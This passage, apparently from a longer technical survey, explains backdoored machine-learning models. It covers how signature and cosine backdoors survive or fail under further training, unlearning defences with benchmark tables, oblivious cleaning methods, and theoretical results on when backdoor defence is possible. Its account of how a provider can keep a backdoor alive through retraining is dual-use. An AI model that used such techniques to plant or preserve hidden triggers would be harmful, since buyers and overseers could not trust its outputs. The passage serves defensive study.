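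Goldwasser and colleagues argue informally that the signature backdoor in a ReLU network survives extra training. Without the key, the bank can't produce a valid signature, so the signature check outputs 0 throughout that training. If the check ends in a ReLU unit, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so gradient descent doesn't update those weights, though it may change the rest of the network.

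The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of post-processing:

- **Changes to several weights at once.** Shifting the same weight in all three copies changes N′ just as it would change N. A bank that recognised the copies could delete two of them and train the third.
- **Weight decay.** This common addition to the loss penalises large weights directly, so its gradient isn't zero. (Shrinking all the weights and thresholds in proportion still wouldn't change a threshold network's answers.)
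- **Pruning.** Removing units could delete the backdoor's circuit.
- **Retraining from scratch.** This discards the provider's weights, but it costs as much as the training the bank wanted to outsource, and a backdoor in the structure survives it.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the cosine backdoor can survive gradient descent. Training only the last layer can't remove it, because the trigger reverses every feature, but adjusting the first layer might. The provider could protect the network by tripling it, but the result would no longer look like the output of the honest algorithm, so the backdoor would no longer be white-box undetectable. A bank able to train the last layer could more simply draw fresh random weights for the first layer and fit the last layer to them.

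### Unlearning in practice

Adversarial unlearning combines further training with a search for the trigger. One such method, I-BAU, takes a small set of clean images and searches for a single change that causes errors on many of them, as a fixed trigger would. It then adjusts the weights so that the change no longer causes errors. This is adversarial training with one shared change instead of a separate change for each image.

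Abad and colleagues tested I-BAU for their 2025 review. The table shows I-BAU's average results on CIFAR-100 over several attacks and networks. It also includes two defences for comparison: NAD, which repairs a network by retraining it on clean images, and BadExpert, which screens inputs instead.

| Defence | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 0.5% poison | Trigger success, 0.5% poison | Accuracy, 20% poison | Trigger success, 20% poison |
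|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 39.4% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 26.2% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 65.1% | 32.0% | 62.1% | 25.0% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 80.1% | 98.7% |

I-BAU held the trigger's success rate to about a quarter, but even when there was no backdoor, accuracy under I-BAU was less than half of that under BadExpert. On ImageNet, I-BAU reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The only defence that worked well there was Metasift, which sifts the data before training, so it can't help someone who has bought a finished model. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what some of them can do.

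Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, retraining on clean images disabled some triggers but not others. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, some repaired networks still responded to other patterns.

Unlearning can't be expected to remove a signature backdoor, because no efficient search can find its triggers.

### Cleaning a model through its answers

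*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, describes how to remove backdoors without looking for them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58 reliably, a user can pick a random number, say 40, and have the program compute 27 + 40, then 58 − 40, and then the sum of the two answers, 67 + 18 = 85. Each calculation involves random numbers, so each answer is wrong with a probability of about 15%, and all three are right more than half the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 27 + 58 wrong.

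A backdoored model resembles this program because it is accurate on average but may be wrong on inputs that an attacker chose. The 2024 paper treats a backdoor as any malicious way of choosing one model from all those with a low average loss. A defence is secure if the cleaned model is essentially the same whichever of those models the provider delivered, so that the provider has no useful influence over the result. The cleaned model can still have the adversarial examples that occur naturally in an honestly trained model.

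The strongest result, Theorem 6.3, applies to inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the entries. For example, a rule that approves a loan if at least two of three conditions hold is:

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The theorem covers tasks whose correct labels are close to a function in which every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least τ. In the loan rule, τ = ½. The bank cleans the delivered model as follows:

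1. Query the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights without trying all 2ⁿ of them.
2. Keep the list of parities and discard everything else about the model.
3. Estimate the weight of each listed parity from fresh labelled examples.
4. Use the resulting weighted sum as the new model.

The provider can influence the result only through the list, and the theorem's conditions determine the list. The delivered model and the ideal rule must each have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the real labels, which is 1/144 in the loan example. Each parity's weight in the model is then within τ/3, or 1/6, of its weight in the rule. In the model, the rule's four parities therefore have weights of at least 1/3 in absolute value, while all others have at most 1/6. A cutoff of 1/4 selects the right four, whatever the provider has done.

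The guarantee requires a very accurate model. If the model answers only +1 or −1, its error rate must be at most (τ/12)², or about 0.17% for the loan rule. For rules that depend on up to 7 of 128 entries, τ can be as small as 1/64, which limits the model to about one error in 590,000 inputs (author's calculation). Cleaning saves the most computation on rules of this kind, which depend on about log n of the n entries. It takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that learning such rules from random examples does not.

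### Cleaning one answer at a time

The bank can also clean a single answer without building a new model. Theorem 7.1 covers scores that are close to a linear function of the input, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. To get a clean score for an input x*, the bank does the following:

1. Pick a random point x in the region, and draw the line from x* through x to the region's edge.
2. Pick a second point x′ on that line, chosen so that x′ by itself is also spread evenly over the region.
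3. Ask the model for its scores at x and x′, and extend the straight line through these scores back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median result.

Picking x′ evenly along the line in the second step would put it too close to x* too often. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre.

The provider may have corrupted the model's answers on every input near x*, which would defeat randomised smoothing. In this method, each query taken by itself is an ordinary random input, and the bank can test beforehand that the model is accurate on such inputs.

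The procedure needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of entries in the input, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples. But extending the line magnifies errors, because x and x′ are usually much closer to each other than to x*. To guarantee a score within δ, the model has to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 entries, a clean score accurate to 0.1 requires a model accurate to 0.00005. The provider can also choose where the score falls within that ±0.1 range. A refined version uses some labelled examples to remove this bias, provided the noise in the real labels is random rather than malicious.

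For polynomials of degree k, the bank queries k + 1 points on each line and fits a polynomial through the outputs. Using the constants in the paper's proof, the author calculates that errors can grow by a factor of about 4 billion for n = 100 and k = 2. Part of this growth is unavoidable. For example, the function 1 − ‖x‖² on a ball of radius 1 equals 1 at the centre, but in high dimensions nearly all of the ball lies close to the surface, where the function is almost 0. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore accurate almost everywhere, and queries to it can't reveal the correct value at the centre.

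All of these methods depend on the structure of the task. If the correct labels follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs don't help determine the correct label for x*, and cleaning is no easier than learning from scratch. The guarantees also require a known distribution of inputs, in practice a uniform one. Loan applications and photographs are not uniformly distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and ask whether broader families of tasks that are common in real data have suitable structure.

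### Which kinds of model can a defender protect?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks each input as it arrives. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a given class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
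4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it would often be impossible to beat. As a result, the game doesn't cover the signature backdoor, whose triggers practically never occur in the ordinary distribution.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To win, the defender learns many functions, each from a small sample of the suspect model's answers. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so most of the learned functions give the original answer at x*. The defender rejects the input if most of these functions disagree with the suspect model. With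 a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the proof's bounds give a failure rate of about 1.5% by the author's calculation.

This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn, but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random and scrambles its code. The backdoored version gives the opposite answer at x*, and the scrambling hides this change even from a defender who has the code and x*. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network, although networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend.

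Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, about one input in a million reaches a given leaf that comes after 20 tests. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker can change its answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The original and backdoored trees must then apply at least 40 tests to x* in total, or they would disagree on too many inputs. The original tree applies 20 or more tests to fewer than 0.1% of inputs, so the backdoored one almost certainly applies more than 20 to x*. The defender can flag any input that needs 20 or more tests, which takes no more computation than running the tree once.

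### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Turan and colleagues) studies what is possible for a given learning task, whatever model or algorithm people use. Its main theorem is that at least one of three things exists for every task. S is the amount of computation needed to learn the task to a low error rate, and inputs are ordinary-looking if the other side can't tell them from real data.

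| Option | What one side can do | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Train an accurate model and produce ordinary-looking inputs that someone given the model can't answer accurately | Anyone with less than about √S computation |
| Adversarial defence | Train an accurate model and flag any set of inputs that causes many errors, without flagging real data | Attackers with less than about √S computation |
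| Transferable attack | Produce ordinary-looking inputs that cause many errors in any model | Anyone with up to S computation |

The watermark is a backdoor that lets its owner recognise a stolen model. Someone with enough computation to train an independent model can answer the same inputs accurately, so the owner won't accuse an honest competitor.

The proof sets up a contest between a party who plants a watermark and one who tries to remove it. This contest always has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy. If the remover does well at equilibrium, its strategy also provides a defence. Otherwise, the planter has inputs that defeat the remover. These inputs form a watermark if someone with more computation can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody can.

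The paper constructs a task that has a transferable attack. Inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a form that allows calculations without decryption. An attacker with about 1/ε steps can learn the line's position to within ε and encrypt a point very close to it. A defender with fewer than about 1/ε² steps can't locate the line precisely enough to classify that point reliably, and the encryption hides the fact that the point is unusually close to the line. For ε = 0.001, an attacker with about 1,000 steps could beat a defender with nearly a million, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that any task with a transferable attack contains a form of cryptographic hardness, and that tasks with a limited VC dimension have a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

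Based on the theorem, the paper suggests as a rule of thumb that a defender facing an attacker with T steps should plan for about T² steps. If a defence with that many steps fails, the paper treats the failure as evidence of a transferable attack. But the theorem also allows for a watermark, and the defence may just have been a poor one, since the proof doesn't provide a practical way to build a good one. The theorem also doesn't determine whether a task like recognising road signs has a defence, a watermark or a transferable attack. Even where a defence exists, the defender has to train the model, so it doesn't help a bank that buys a model from a provider it can't trust.
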